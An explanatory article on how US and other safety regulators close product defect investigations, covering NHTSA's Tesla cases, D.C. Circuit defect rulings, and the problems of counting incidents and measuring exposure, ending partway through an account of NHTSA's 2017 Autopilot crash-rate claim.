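# How safety regulators decide that a defect investigation can be closed as low risk

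## What closing a defect investigation means

A defect investigation is a safety regulator's inquiry into whether a product in public use has a fault that could injure or kill people. Regulators of cars, aircraft and medical devices regularly run these inquiries, often based on a few reports about a new product. Closure is the decision to stop investigating, with or without a remedy. Sometimes the manufacturer has already repaired nearly every affected product. In other cases the regulator judges the risk too low to justify more work, and that judgement may rest on a handful of incidents and a rough idea of how much people have used the product.

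### The agencies

In the United States, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), part of the Department of Transportation, regulates vehicle safety. Its Office of Defects Investigation (ODI) gathers reports of faults, investigates them and oversees recalls. The government does not approve car models before they go on sale, so safety regulation depends heavily on this later work. Federal law requires manufacturers to tell NHTSA about any defect that creates an unreasonable risk of a crash, injury or death, and to offer owners a free remedy. If a manufacturer refuses, NHTSA can order a recall and the Department of Justice can go to court to enforce it. According to NHTSA's *Risk-Based Processes for Safety Defect Analysis and Management of Recalls* (2020), manufacturers ordinarily file a recall before NHTSA has to order one.

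Two US agencies divide the work in aviation. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies aircraft designs and can issue an airworthiness directive, a legally binding order to inspect, repair or restrict an aircraft type. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent agency, says it investigates every civil aviation accident in the country, determines probable causes and issues safety recommendations. It can take charge of wreckage and subpoena evidence, as the aviation insurer Global Aerospace notes, but it cannot order an airline or a manufacturer to change anything. In May 2026, after investigating several runway overruns, the NTSB recommended that the FAA update its matrix for assessing runway conditions, but the decision was the FAA's. An accident investigation can therefore end with a probable cause identified while the FAA is still deciding what to do about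 the rest of the fleet.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, from thermometers to heart valves. Unlike NHTSA, it reviews many products before sale, and it looks most closely at those that could do the most harm. After sale, manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions to the agency. Its staff look for a signal, which is a pattern in the reports that suggests a new or larger risk. The FDA can then ask for more data, warn doctors and patients, or seek a recall.

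In the European Union, national authorities such as Germany's Federal Motor Transport Authority handle vehicle recalls, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency issues airworthiness directives, and national authorities supervise medical devices under common EU rules. The British counterparts are the Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency, the Civil Aviation Authority and the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency. The Air Accidents Investigation Branch fills the NTSB's role.

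### One vehicle case, from complaint to closure

NHTSA divides its work into data collection, data review, investigation and recall management. A case about Tesla steering went through all four.

In data collection, ODI gathers complaints from the public, more than 6,000 a month in 2020, and reports that manufacturers must file about injury claims, warranty repairs and faults seen in the field. In data review, its staff discard complaints unrelated to safety, search for similar ones, and rank the rest on a matrix of severity and frequency. In 2023, owners of that year's Tesla Model 3 and Model Y began to complain that the steering had become heavy or had stopped responding. By July, ODI had twelve complaints, five from owners who reported that they could not steer at all and seven from owners who reported losing power assistance.

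On July 28, 2023, ODI opened a preliminary evaluation, the first formal stage, covering an estimated 280,000 cars (NHTSA, *ODI Resume*, 2023). At this stage the agency requires the manufacturer to hand over its own records. Investigators also interviewed owners and inspected a crashed car together with Tesla. They counted 2,388 complaints, of which 124 came directly from owners and 2,264, about eighteen times as many, came from Tesla's files (NHTSA, *ODI Resume*, 2024). The summary table in the same document lists 2,191 complaints, after the removal of duplicates. The investigators linked one crash and no injuries to the fault.

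ODI moves a case to an engineering analysis, the second formal stage, when it needs more information, tests or comparisons with other manufacturers' vehicles. It opened one in this case on February 1, 2024, covering 334,569 cars. Of the 2,191 complaints, 2,187 concerned cars with one of two steering rack part numbers, and the other four had no part number on file.

In early 2025 Tesla recalled 376,241 cars. According to NHTSA's recall notice, a circuit board could be overstressed, causing power steering assistance to fail when a car stopped and then accelerated again. The remedy was a software update sent remotely. Tesla wrote in its *Revised Chronology of the Defect Determination for SB-25-00-004* that the recall was not a response to the investigation, and that Tesla's design prevents the loss of assistance while a car is moving. That account is hard to reconcile with complaints from some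 owners, who had alleged that the steering locked while they were driving, in one case at 75 miles per hour.

By April 2026, all but 528 of the cars had the update, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 25V092* (2026). Quartz (2026) reported that the agency closed the engineering analysis on June 25, citing the recall. The preliminary evaluation had taken 188 days against a target of 120, and the engineering analysis had taken 875 days against a target of 365.

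### How few complaints become investigations

In 2019 NHTSA received 75,267 complaints, judged that 32,482 of them needed substantive review, conducted 88 formal investigations and oversaw 966 recalls. That is about one investigation for every 855 complaints and 11 recalls for every investigation.

Recalls outnumber investigations because manufacturers start most recalls themselves. According to *Before the Recall*, the law firm Honigman's guide for the car industry, the vast majority of recent recalls began with little or no involvement from NHTSA. The agency credits its regular informal talks with manufacturers, where they go over data together before anyone opens a case. The recall total also includes recalls for violations of federal safety standards, which another office investigates.

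The Department of Transportation inspector general's audit *NHTSA Has Not Fully Established and Applied Its Risk-Based Process* (2023) gives 88 as the number of investigations that ODI opened in 2019, but NHTSA elsewhere reports 37. The larger number probably includes cases that ODI carried over from earlier years. Little has changed since. For the four quarters to March 2026, NHTSA's *Office of Defects Investigation Quarterly Metrics* add up to 76,304 complaints, 38 new investigations and 1,008 recalls.

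NHTSA makes most of its decisions not to pursue a suspected defect before opening a formal case. These decisions produce no closing resume, the short public document that gives the agency's reasons for closing or upgrading a case. Outsiders can therefore study only the closures of cases that had already looked serious enough to investigate.

### Four ways a case ends

Some investigations close with no further action. In March 2023 NHTSA's Office of Defects Investigation (ODI) began to investigate two new Tesla Model Ys whose steering wheels had come off on the road. Workers had removed and refitted both wheels during repairs at the end of the production line, and both cars had reached their owners without the bolt that holds the wheel on. *ODI Resume* (2026), NHTSA's closing summary, covers 120,089 cars and reports no third case. Both wheels had come off within the first 400 miles, whereas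 the cars under investigation and comparable Teslas had since averaged 33,000 miles, so any other car without the bolt should already have failed. NHTSA closed the case in April 2026 and asked nothing further of Tesla.

The same month, ODI closed a case on Actually Smart Summon, a feature that lets a Tesla owner move the car across a parking lot by phone. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026) lists 159 incidents, 97 of them crashes, among an estimated 2,585,000 cars, with no injuries. Tesla had sent out six software updates, which NHTSA linked to particular failures, such as two crashes with snow on the cameras and one involving a garage gate. NHTSA attributed almost all the incidents to the system or the user not fully detecting the surroundings. It closed the case citing the incidents' low frequency and low severity, so the updates were only part of the justification.

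Unlike a fix of this kind, a recall obliges the manufacturer to notify owners, offer a free remedy and report completion rates to NHTSA for at least six quarters. ODI also uses a looser term, "field action", which the inspector general observed it has never defined. People generally use it for recalls, extended warranties and customer service campaigns. According to Claims Journal's *NHTSA Closes Engineering Analysis on 2 Million Nissan Vehicles* (2025), ODI ended an engineering analysis of about two million Nissans, whose rear suspension arms could crack and corrode, after Nissan redesigned the part and repaired some of the cars under a customer satisfaction campaign.

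An investigation can close with a recall, in which the manufacturer accepts that a safety defect exists. ODI closed a preliminary evaluation of engine failures in 454,840 Nissans, with 1,878 reported incidents and 12 crashes or fires, after Nissan issued a recall (Claims Journal, *NHTSA Closes Engine Failure Probe Into 454,840 Nissan Vehicles*, 2025). NHTSA can still open a recall query, an inquiry into whether a recall has worked. It opened one on Waymo's driverless cars in November 2026. Most of the incidents it had identified of the cars passing stopped school buses happened after the software update meant to prevent them.

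When NHTSA upgrades a preliminary evaluation to an engineering analysis, it marks the earlier file as closed, although the concern has grown. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026) on Tesla's driver-assistance system in glare, fog and similar conditions is one example. It covers nine crashes, one of them fatal, and the investigators suspected under-reporting because of gaps in Tesla's data. A count of closed preliminary evaluations that doesn't separate out upgrades will overstate how often the agency was reassured.

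### What "closed" leaves open

The resumes for the steering wheel and Summon investigations end with nearly the same words. In the Summon version, closing the investigation "does not constitute a finding that a safety-related defect does not exist", and the agency reserves the right to act later. Closing an investigation means that the regulator has stopped work on it. It does not show that the product is safe, which would require evidence that the risk is below some acceptable level.

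The sentence is standard, so readers have to look at the reasons above it to judge how strong the evidence was. In the missing-bolts case, investigators had a cause, a mileage by which the fault should have appeared, and a fleet that had driven far past that mileage. In the Summon case, they had "millions" of uses, with no exact figure, and a series of minor impacts that had not yet hurt anyone.

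### Incidents, exposure and severity

The reasons for closing an investigation as low risk nearly always combine a few quantities. An incident is one event in which the suspected fault appeared, whether or not anyone was harmed. Exposure is the amount of use in which an incident could have happened, such as miles, flight hours, sessions or implanted devices. The incident rate is the number of incidents divided by exposure. Severity is how bad the consequences are, or could credibly be, when the fault appears.

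Suppose two car models each have ten reported brake failures. Drivers have covered 1 billion miles in the first model and 50 million in the second. The first model's incident rate is one per 100 million miles, and the second's is twenty times higher, at one per 5 million.

Now suppose that the failures in the first model killed three people and those in the second killed nobody. This is only weak evidence that the first model's failures are more severe. At the first model's rate of three deaths per billion miles, the second model would average 0.15 deaths over its 50 million miles, so it would probably have no deaths even if it were just as deadly.

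### The two errors and who pays for them

A closure is premature if the evidence was too weak to show that the risk was low, even if the product turns out to be safe. This is different from closing a case on a dangerous product, which can happen even when the regulator has been careful. It is also different from pursuing a harmless product.

The first error harms drivers, passengers and bystanders, most of whom don't know that anyone had looked into the fault. The harm can be very large when a part is common. As of January 2023, ruptured airbag inflators from the supplier Takata had killed 24 people and injured more than 400 in the United States, according to an NHTSA count cited by the inspector general. The manufacturer may later have to pay for lawsuits and a bigger recall.

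The manufacturer bears most of the direct burden of the second error, through engineers' time, damage to its reputation and sometimes an unnecessary recall. Ford put the cost of one recall repair, for vehicle fires, at $570 million, according to a headline in Claims Journal. Owners lose an afternoon at the dealer. The error also affects other drivers, because investigators are scarce and a dangerous fault may wait while they work on a harmless one. From 2018 to 2021 ODI opened an average of 17 preliminary evaluations and 4 engineering analyses a year. The preliminary evaluations from 2018 and 2019 that the inspector general sampled had been open for 617 days on average. NHTSA lost about a quarter of its staff in 2025, according to a report carried by Mondaq.

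A manufacturer is better placed to argue its case than the people a defect may injure. It knows what a recall would cost and exchanges letters and data with the agency throughout the investigation, while someone whom an uncorrected fault will injure next year has no reason to write in. This does not prove that regulators close investigations too readily. The inspector general found that one of ODI's measures of success is the number of vehicles recalled each year, which gives it an incentive to seek recalls.

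More evidence can reduce both errors, but gathering it takes time, and people keep using the product meanwhile. NHTSA kept the steering wheel case open for more than three years over two incidents. During that time, the cars accumulated much of the mileage that made the closure convincing. If more cars had left the factory without the bolt, the evidence would instead have come from incidents involving their drivers.

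## The legal tests for an unacceptable risk

NHTSA closed the Tesla steering wheel case without needing anyone's agreement. To force a recall that Tesla refused, the government would have had to prove to a federal judge that the cars had a safety defect. Few cases reach court, but investigators and manufacturers both know what evidence a judge would require, and this affects how long an agency keeps a case open.

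### What the Safety Act requires

The National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966, now part of title 49 of the US Code, requires recalls for defects related to motor vehicle safety. The government must prove both the defect and its relation to safety. Section 30102 defines a defect as including any defect in performance, construction, components or materials, which is circular. The official text on govinfo defines motor vehicle safety as performance that protects the public against "unreasonable risk of accidents" arising from a vehicle's design, construction or performance, and against unreasonable risk of death or injury in an accident.

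Before ordering a recall, NHTSA must make an initial decision that a safety defect exists, give the manufacturer a chance to respond and then make a final decision. If the dispute goes to court, the judge holds a trial *de novo*, hearing the evidence afresh without deferring to the agency. The government must show that its case is more likely true than not. The statute does not fully define "defect" or "unreasonable", so most of their meaning comes from decisions of the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington.

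### How many failures make a defect

The D.C. Circuit first interpreted the Act's defect notification provisions, which require manufacturers to warn owners, in *United States of America v. General Motors Corporation* (1975), usually known as *Wheels*. General Motors (GM) had fitted about 200,000 pickup trucks with 810,000 wheels of one type, and some of the wheels had failed suddenly. GM blamed owners for overloading their trucks, often with campers, and argued that only failures within the specified loads should count. The trial judge had held that a large number of failures proved a defect, whatever the cause.

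The appeals court rejected both positions. It held that a vehicle has a defect if it is subject to "a significant number of failures in normal ...". Normal operation includes misuse that a manufacturer should expect, such as moderate overloading. Failures from age and wear do not count. The judges explained in a footnote that a "significant" number is any number that is not *de minimis*, or trivial. Whether a number is significant depends on the failure rate, the failure rates of comparable parts and the part's importance to safe driving. The failures need not amount to a substantial percentage of the parts produced.

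In *Wheels*, 160 owners had sworn to 436 failures, and a statistician estimated that the government could have documented 1,503 by contacting every owner who had reported one. Even the larger figure is only about one wheel in 540, but the court had no doubt that it was significant. The government did not have to explain why the wheels broke. The wheels were meant to last as long as the truck, so a significant number of failures created a presumption that owners had used their trucks normally, and GM had to prove gross abuse. The court gave GM a chance to do so because some of the government's own witnesses described very heavy loads. One truck weighed 9,700 pounds, while the weight limits for these trucks ranged from 5,500 to 6,700.

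The judges also read "unreasonable" as requiring a common-sense balance between safety and cost, since manufacturers cannot build parts that never fail. Lawyers still advise the car industry on this basis. According to the law firm Honigman, no set number of incidents establishes a defect, and fewer are needed when the consequences are severe.

### Forecasts of future injuries

A manufacturer may concede a defect but argue that it will hurt hardly anyone. GM did this with its 1959 and 1960 Cadillacs. Their pitman arm, a part that links the steering wheel to the front wheels, could snap, but GM argued that this happened only during parking and slow turns, when losing the steering was not dangerous.

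GM's expert, Alan Tetelman, forecast the harm by multiplying the expected number of future failures by the chance that a failure would cause an accident and by the average severity of such accidents. In a survey, 17 of 613 owners had reported a broken pitman arm, and Tetelman used this result to estimate that about 250 more would fail. GM's files listed 158 events, of which the company had confirmed about 64 as pitman arm failures, two of them involving accidents. Tetelman predicted one incapacitating injury, one lesser injury and less than a 1 percent chance of a death. The trial judge ruled for GM, noting that the cars had covered about 24 billion miles with no documented injury from the fault.

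The D.C. Circuit reversed that ruling in a few sentences in *United States v. General Motors Corporation* (1977). GM had sold six times as many replacement arms for these Cadillacs as for neighboring model years, the arms had broken while people were driving, and drivers lost control when an arm broke. Nobody disputed these facts, and the majority held that they showed an unreasonable risk, so no trial was needed.

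Judge Harold Leventhal, who had written the *Wheels* opinion, dissented in part. He would have let a manufacturer try to prove that the failures were harmless, but thought Tetelman's forecast could not prove this. Sales of replacement arms pointed to thousands of failures, and GM had not tried to show that its 64 failures were typical. It had also set aside some 19 accidents that it could not confirm as pitman arm failures. Two accidents in 64 failures imply about eight in the next 250, but including the accidents GM set aside gives 21 in all 158 events, which would imply about 33.

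Later that year the D.C. Circuit went further in *United States of America v. General Motors Corporation* (1977). Workers had badly fitted a plug in some carburetors, and if it came loose, gasoline could spill onto the engine and catch fire. GM acknowledged 665 reported fires but forecast no more than three future injuries. The judges assumed that the forecast was accurate and still ruled against GM. They reasoned that some cars were certain to catch fire, that luck and quick reactions had prevented many serious injuries so far, and that even an "exceedingly small" number of injuries was too many.

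NHTSA can still decide for itself that the expected harm is too small to pursue, although that ruling, taken alone, would leave little room to close a case as low risk. The ruling applied to an admitted assembly fault with dangerous results, and to a manufacturer resisting an order that the agency had already issued. NHTSA had earlier chosen not to pursue these same carburetors. Around 1970 it relied on GM's prediction that failures would fall sharply and decided not to make the company notify owners. The prediction proved "wholly inaccurate", in the court's words, and the agency issued its order in 1974.

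### Why the government lost the X-car case

NHTSA alleged that the rear wheels of GM's front-wheel-drive 1980 X-cars locked too early under braking and made the cars spin. It claimed to have more than 4,000 complaints, and twelve drivers testified. The government still lost at trial and on appeal, in the D.C. Circuit's *United States v. General Motors Corporation* (1988).

Unlike a broken wheel, a skid does not by itself show that a car has failed, because any car will skid if the driver brakes too hard for the road. Most of the reported skids (82.5 percent) had happened on wet, snowy or icy surfaces. The government therefore had to show that X-cars skidded in conditions where a sound car would not have. GM and NHTSA tested 302 X-cars and 528 comparable cars. They found no engineering cause, could not reproduce the incidents, and found X-cars no more prone to rear-wheel lock-up than their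 competitors.

NHTSA also argued that X-cars drew far more complaints than other models. But in January 1983 it had given television networks film of an X-car spinning out of control, and an estimated 53 million people saw the footage. GM and NHTSA received more reports in the two weeks after the broadcast than in the previous three and a half years. Before the broadcast, they had 124 complaints about the 611,651 cars still in dispute, or about 20 per 100,000.

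That rate was similar to the rates for cars whose investigations NHTSA had closed without finding a defect, and slightly lower than the rate for some 1967–1972 Dodge Darts and Plymouth Valiants. The court counted this in GM's favor. Closing an investigation can make later cases harder for NHTSA to win, because a manufacturer can cite the complaint rate that the agency tolerated.

The court ruled narrowly. It did not say that complaints can never prove a defect, and it did not require NHTSA to explain a failure's cause, although a trial judge may consider the lack of an explanation. It also left open whether overall accident statistics can show that a rare fault is safe. NHTSA had argued that driver error causes so many crashes that a rare braking fault would not show up in the totals, and the court called the arguments on this point "substantial".

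### The tests for aircraft and medical devices

In aviation, under section 39.5 of title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations, the FAA issues an airworthiness directive when it finds that an unsafe condition exists in a product and is likely to exist or develop in others of the same type design. The test does not depend on a count of failures, so one damaged aircraft can be enough if its design or manufacture makes the same damage likely elsewhere. The regulation sets no numerical limit, though FAA engineers use risk thresholds to apply it. A directive is a binding rule, so the FAA does not have to win a trial before it takes effect. An operator can challenge it in a federal appeals court, which accepts the agency's findings of fact if substantial evidence supports them.

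Section 518 of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act sets different risk thresholds for different FDA orders on medical devices. The FDA can order a manufacturer to notify doctors and patients if a device presents an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to public health. To order a recall, it must find a reasonable probability that the device would cause serious harm to health or death. It first orders the company to stop distributing the device, then offers a hearing before requiring the recall. Manufacturers carry out most recalls voluntarily, and they must report to the FDA any correction or removal they make to reduce a risk to health.

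When a company recalls a device or considers doing so, FDA scientists carry out a health hazard evaluation under section 7.41 of title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations. They consider:

- whether the product has already caused disease or injury;
- whether existing conditions could expose people to a hazard;
- which groups will use the product, and which of them face the greatest risk;
- how serious the hazard is;
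- how likely it is to occur;
- what its immediate and long-term consequences would be.

The regulation gives these factors no weights and sets no cutoff, and FDA staff have wide latitude in applying them. The agency uses the result to place the recall in one of three classes by seriousness.

### Proof to compel, none to close

NHTSA opened its X-car investigation in July 1981 and lost the appeal in 1988, after a 113-day trial. It could have closed the case at the start just by writing down its reasons. No statute requires the agency to prove that a risk is low before it closes an investigation.

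The legal tests affect investigations long before anyone goes to court. NHTSA's *Office Procedures for Conducting Defect Investigations* (1991) told staff to gather evidence thorough enough to support litigation. It also allowed them, "in light of judicial decisions", to pass over some kinds of complaint, such as premature brake pad wear and engine trouble that gives ample warning. A single report could still justify opening a case if the consequences were severe enough, as with an instrument panel that shattered when an occupant's head struck it.

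An agency may also settle a case that it thinks it could lose. By 1980 NHTSA had more than 23,000 reports of Ford cars slipping from park into reverse, often after the driver had got out. The agency made an initial decision that a defect existed, and its administrator wanted to order a recall of about ten million cars. The Secretary of Transportation never signed the final decision. The department accepted warning letters and dashboard stickers and closed the case.

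Consumer groups sued, and the D.C. Circuit upheld the settlement in *Center for Auto Safety, Inc., et al. v. Drew Lewis* (1982). The judges found that NHTSA would have had great difficulty proving a defect, because the way drivers handled the gear lever seemed to play a large part. Trying to prove it in court would probably have taken at least four years, and about six million of the cars would have left the road by then. The case was also occupying six of the defect office's 32 engineers full time. In *Auto Safety* (1986), GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found the settlement's effectiveness still in question and recommended further action.

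### Who can challenge a closure

Manufacturers can contest a recall order at a full trial, but people who think an agency closed a case too soon have much weaker rights. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), prisoners facing execution asked the FDA to act against the use of certain drugs for lethal injection, and the agency refused. The Supreme Court held that courts should presume they cannot review an agency's decision not to enforce the law. GAO's *Motor Vehicle Safety* (1990) lists the exceptions: the agency wrongly believes it lacks authority, its policy amounts to abandoning its legal duties, or it violates constitutional rights. Congress can also provide for review by statute.

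The Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, sued after NHTSA refused its petition to reopen an investigation of Fords built between 1966 and 1979. NHTSA's regulations required it to grant a petition if there was a "reasonable possibility" that it would end up issuing the requested order. A divided D.C. Circuit panel ruled in 1987 that judges could examine the agency's evidence, but after a rehearing with one new member, the panel reversed itself in *Center for Auto Safety v. Elizabeth H. Dole* (1988). The judges held that NHTSA could consider its resources, its priorities and its chances of finding proof and winning in court, and that the regulation gave them no way to review how it weighed these factors.

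The *Dole* ruling concerned a refusal to reopen a case. In 1990 GAO found no court ruling on whether anyone could challenge a decision to close a case without a recall, but the reasoning in *Dole* seems to cover such decisions too.

The main argument for this discretion is that an agency with a few dozen engineers has to choose which cases to pursue, and a judge who sees one case cannot compare it with the others that need the engineers' time. Transportation officials told GAO they feared many lawsuits over cases they had dropped, which would pull engineers and lawyers away from the ones they were pursuing. The department made a similar point in the case over the Ford transmission settlement, saying in an affidavit that the workload had impaired other investigations.

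Chief Judge Patricia Wald, dissenting in *Dole*, answered that NHTSA had not relied on resources. She said its published reasons were technical, chiefly the lack of new engineering evidence, and that a court could check them. The Center's director argued that only one group had sued over a denied petition since Congress created the procedure in 1974, and that the prospect of review would make the agency consider possible opposition.

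The early history of *Wheels* gives the critics some support. In 1969 the agency accepted GM's offer to replace wheels free on the trucks with campers or other special bodies, which were about 50,000 of the 200,000. GM wanted the case closed for good, but the agency reserved the right to act again. The consumer advocate Ralph Nader and others sued over the remaining trucks, and in June 1970 a judge told the agency to continue investigating and report back. The agency then reported 98 known failures on ordinary trucks, and in November it ordered GM to notify the owners. The agency had already said it was still surveying those trucks, so the lawsuit may only have sped up the investigation.

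Fear of losing in court also accounts for some closures. GAO examined 25 cases, covering roughly 37 million vehicles, in which NHTSA had asked for a recall and then closed the investigation without one. The agency had judged the risk insufficient in 21. It closed one after losing a federal appeal, and three more because they resembled that case. In 1989 a Senate committee approved a bill that would have let courts review denied petitions, but not closures. The Senate removed the provision on the floor before passing the bill.

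## Counting incidents and measuring exposure

NHTSA had judged the risk insufficient in most of the closures that GAO examined. Such judgements usually start from an incident rate, but investigators rarely know exactly how many incidents occurred or how much the product was used. They never hear about some incidents, and often only the manufacturer has a good record of use. If investigators miss half of the incidents, the rate they calculate will be half the true rate, but it will be twice the true rate if they miss half of the miles driven.

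### Where the reports come from

Anyone can send NHTSA a complaint about a vehicle, online or by telephone, whether or not they own it. The agency asks for the vehicle's identification number and repair records but does not require them, or even a name. Investigators read the complaints daily, and NHTSA publishes them with personal details removed. Complaints arrive quickly and in the driver's own words, but they depend on the driver suspecting a fault in the car and knowing where to report it.

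Manufacturers file quarterly early warning reports covering production totals, claims of death, injury and property damage, warranty claims, consumer complaints, and field reports, in which employees or dealers describe a failure. They give details of each death or injury claim but report most of the rest as totals coded by component, which NHTSA's statisticians search for outliers. NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* describe large gaps in the reports. A manufacturer need not report a death unless someone has claimed or alleged a defect, low-volume manufacturers need not report injuries, and the reports do not identify vehicles with driving automation.

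Under 14 CFR 121.703, a US airline must send the FAA a service difficulty report within days of certain failures, such as a fire or an engine shutdown in flight, even if nobody complains or gets hurt. The list includes cracks and corrosion beyond accepted limits, so the FAA can learn of a weakness that a mechanic found before it causes an incident. Mechanics who work for car owners don't have to report the defects they find.

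For driving automation, NHTSA created a separate channel in 2021, the Standing General Order, which requires named companies to report certain crashes. It covers Level 2 driver assistance, which steers and controls speed while the driver keeps watching the road, and automated driving systems, which do all of the driving, at least under some conditions. The current version, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on June 16, 2025, and runs for three years from its issue that April.

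A company must report a crash on a public road if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact and the crash had one of these results:

- a death;
- someone going to hospital for treatment;
- a vehicle striking a pedestrian, cyclist, motorcyclist or other vulnerable road user;
- an airbag deployment;
- a vehicle needing a tow, for automated driving systems only.

These reports are due within five days. Companies running automated driving systems must also file monthly reports on less serious crashes, mainly those with more than $1,000 of damage. The duty to report begins when a company hears of a crash from any source, including a news story or a lawsuit, even if it has not verified the facts.

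Investigators use these reports directly. When it upgraded its case on Tesla's driver assistance in poor visibility, NHTSA (2026) identified the crashes by their Standing General Order numbers and listed six more for analysis. The order covers only crashes, though, so a car that speeds past a school without hitting anything triggers no report, however often it happens. In October 2026 NHTSA (2026) opened a defect petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis exceed the speed limit in active school zones. The file lists four incidents, none of them from manufacturer reports. Three are social media posts that came with the petition, and the fourth is a complaint to the agency, possibly the petition itself.

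### What moves the count

The definition of an incident can greatly change the count. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, studied crashes of Level 4 vehicles, which drive themselves within limited areas, by reading the companies' reports to NHTSA. They judged that a reasonable person would have told the police about only 22 percent of the crashes, even with the doubtful cases included.

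The researchers needed this filter because their figures for human drivers came from police reports. After applying it, they found that Waymo's driverless cars had a crash rate 68 percent lower than that of human drivers in the same areas and years. If the 22 percent share held for Waymo's driverless cars, counting every federal report would have put their crash rate about 45 percent above that of human drivers. NHTSA's study of the cost of crashes in 2019 estimated that about 60 percent of property-damage crashes and 32 percent of injury crashes are not reported to the police. Human drivers therefore probably crash more often than police records show, and Waymo's advantage may be larger than 68 percent.

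Counts from before and after a change in definition also can't be compared directly. Before June 2025, companies had to report a Level 2 crash if a vehicle needed a tow. That requirement has ended, so a fall in Level 2 reports after that date would not by itself show that the systems had improved.

Publicity can raise the number of reported incidents without any change in the product. In the X-car case, a television broadcast prompted a large number of reports, so the D.C. Circuit used only the complaints made before the broadcast. That works when an investigator can date the publicity, but it excludes real incidents that people had not thought to report until they saw the news. Publicity also affects reporting under the Standing General Order, because a news story can give a company notice of a crash that its own systems missed.

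Missing logs lower the count by different amounts for different manufacturers. Some cars send crash data to the manufacturer within minutes, while others send none, so the manufacturer learns of a crash only if the owner gets in touch and mentions that the system was on. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, the agency's guide to the data, warns that a company with better telemetry may report more crashes because it knows about more of them. Ranking manufacturers by the number of reports would penalize those that monitor their cars most closely. Even good telemetry can leave gaps, as investigators suspected in the Tesla visibility case.

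Investigators can sometimes measure part of the under-reporting by comparing two sources. In the Tesla steering case, NHTSA's complaint system contained about 5 percent of the reports received by the agency or Tesla, and some owners had presumably told neither. In *Wheels*, owners had sworn to about 29 percent of the failures that a statistician thought the government could have documented. These shares differ too much for NHTSA to multiply every complaint count by a standard factor.

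A comparison between two similar models is still valid when failures are under-reported, as long as owners of both models report the same share of them. Investigators often rely on this assumption when they compare a suspect car with its competitors. It fails if one model has had more publicity, better telemetry or owners who complain more readily.

### Choosing a unit of exposure

The number of vehicles sold is the easiest measure of exposure to obtain because manufacturers already report how many they have built, but it counts a new car the same as one that has covered 100,000 miles. Counting miles driven corrects for this but requires odometer readings or telemetry. For a feature that drivers switch on and off, an investigator may want the miles driven with it on, or the number of sessions, meaning separate occasions of use.

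In the Actually Smart Summon case, the incident rate depends heavily on how exposure is measured. NHTSA's 159 incidents come to about 6 per 100,000 cars, but that count may include many cars whose owners never used the feature and so could not have had an incident with it. The agency said only that the feature had been used in millions of sessions. The rate would be about 80 incidents per million sessions if there were two million sessions, and about 16 if there were ten million.

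Airlines record flight hours and the number of flights for maintenance, so aviation usually has better exposure data. The choice between hours and flights still matters because pressurizing the cabin stresses the fuselage once per flight. An aircraft on short routes therefore accumulates that stress faster per hour than one crossing oceans. For implanted medical devices with parts that wear out, years of use are a better measure than the number implanted, which doesn't reflect how long each device has been in a patient. The FDA's public database of device reports doesn't include the number implanted or the years of use.

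Suppose two manufacturers sell cars with lane-keeping systems, and each system has had 20 incidents. Drivers of model A use the system on long highway trips, averaging 100 miles a session. Drivers of model B use theirs in town, averaging 5 miles a session.

| | Model A | Model B | Which looks worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents | 20 | 20 | Neither |
| Cars sold | 200,000 | 100,000 | |
| Miles with system on | 400 million | 50 million | |
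| Sessions | 4 million | 10 million | |
| Incidents per 100,000 cars | 10 | 20 | B, by 2 times |
| Incidents per 100 million miles | 5 | 40 | B, by 8 times |
| Incidents per million sessions | 5 | 2 | A, by 2.5 times |

All three rates are correct, so an investigator has to choose between them based on how the fault arises. If the system tends to fail in the first seconds after a driver switches it on, each session is one chance of failure, and model A has the worse system. If it fails at unusual road markings, miles are the better unit. But city miles contain more of these markings than highway miles, so the gap between the models may partly reflect where people drive. A manufacturer that supplies the exposure data can also pick the unit that makes its product look safer, so it helps if the regulator chooses the unit before asking for the figures.

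Standing General Order reports contain no exposure data, and companies need not tell NHTSA how many vehicles they have on the road or how far those vehicles have traveled. Teoh and his coauthors could calculate rates for Waymo because they had mileage from the company. In the robotaxi petition, NHTSA gives an estimate of 1,000 vehicles but no mileage, although a taxi may travel several times as far as a private car in a year.

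The incidents and the exposure must cover the same vehicles over the same period, whatever unit measures exposure. NHTSA broke this rule in its first investigation of Tesla's Autopilot.

### The 40 percent claim

On May 7, 2016, a Tesla Model S hit a truck crossing a highway near Williston, Florida, killing the car's driver. Autopilot was on. It combined cruise control that adjusts to traffic with Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane. NHTSA calculated that the truck should have been visible for at least seven seconds before the crash, but the driver did not brake or steer. The agency opened a preliminary evaluation of 43,781 cars (PE16-007) on June 28, 2016, and closed it on January 19, 2017.

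In its closing report, NHTSA (2017) found no defect and no incident in which the systems had failed to perform as designed. The summary table lists zero complaints, crashes and deaths, although a death in a Florida crash had prompted the investigation. That crash did not count as a failure to perform as designed, because automatic braking systems of the time were not meant to respond to crossing traffic and Tesla told drivers to keep watching the road. Investigators also reviewed crashes in which an airbag had deployed with Autopilot on or within 15 seconds of a change out of it, but they published no total.

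The report also gave a crash rate. Tesla had supplied mileage and airbag data on cars with the Autopilot hardware and software package, and NHTSA used them to compare airbag deployments before and after Autosteer was available in each car. A bar chart showed 1.3 deployments per million miles before and 0.8 after. The agency wrote that the rate had "dropped by almost 40 percent". It did not publish the number of deployments or miles behind the chart.

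Quality Control Systems Corporation, a small statistical firm in Maryland, requested the data under the Freedom of Information Act and eventually sued to get them. The firm's *NHTSA's Implausible Safety Claim for Tesla's Autosteer Driver Assistance System* (2019) reconstructs the calculation. NHTSA had counted 86 airbag deployments in 64.8 million miles before Autosteer and 192 in 235.9 million miles after it. These totals give rates of 1.33 and 0.81 per million miles, a fall of 39 percent, so the arithmetic was right.

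The error was in the mileage data. NHTSA had asked Tesla for each car's mileage when it received Autosteer. Tesla instead supplied the last odometer reading before installation and the first reading after it, and for many cars one or both were missing. The firm sorted the cars by what their mileage data contained.

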